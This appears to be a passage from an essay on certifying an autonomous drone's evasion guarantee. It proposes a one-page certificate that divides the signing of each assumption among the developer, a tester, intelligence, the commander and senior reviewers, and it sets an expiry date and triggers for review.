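Commanders can vouch for assumptions that nobody could promise years in advance, such as that no second pursuer is in range today. The directive already requires those who authorize the use of an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*). Commanders can hardly take appropriate care when relying on a guarantee if they haven't been told its assumptions.

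The most sensible arrangement is probably to divide the envelope and have whoever knows most about each assumption sign it. The senior reviewers would then sign for the remaining risk, including any assumption nobody was willing to sign.

### What a certificate would contain

For the drone, such a certificate could fit on a page:

| Entry | Content | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The drone stays more than 20 m from its pursuer for the whole chase | Developer |
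| Envelope | One pursuer, detected at 1,000 m or more, with open air ahead; his speed advantage multiplied by his endurance is below 830 m | Developer |
| Evidence about the drone | A proof that a second team has checked; flight trials of speed and turning; radar trials with small targets | Independent tester |
| Evidence about the opponent | A 90% chance that the enemy has no pursuer beyond the 830 m limit | Intelligence agency |
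| Conditions on the day | No second pursuer in range and no obstacles ahead | Commander |
| Remaining risk | What could go wrong outside the envelope, and why the mission is worth it | Senior reviewers |
| Expiry | Four months after the date of the intelligence | Senior reviewers |

The certificate's expiry date depends on how quickly the enemy can change. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that the enemy fields a pursuer beyond the limit. The agency's 90% confidence then falls to just under 80% after four months and to 62% after a year. If the reviewers want at least 80%, they have to renew the certificate about every four months. Renewal needn't take long, because the proof remains valid unless the drone itself has changed, so the reviewers only have to recheck the entries about the opponent.

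The owners should review the certificate before it expires if the enemy unveils a faster prototype or captures a drone and can study its software, or if a new version of the radar software changes the detection range. Sightings of pursuers can also justify a review, so the drones' monitors should record how fast each pursuer flew and how long it kept going, and send that data to the analysts who signed.

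A loss is the most important trigger. If a single pursuer catches a drone that detected him at 1,000 m in open air, either he was beyond the 830 m limit or something in the proof or the trials was wrong. Until the owners find out which, they should treat the certificate as suspended for every drone of that type.
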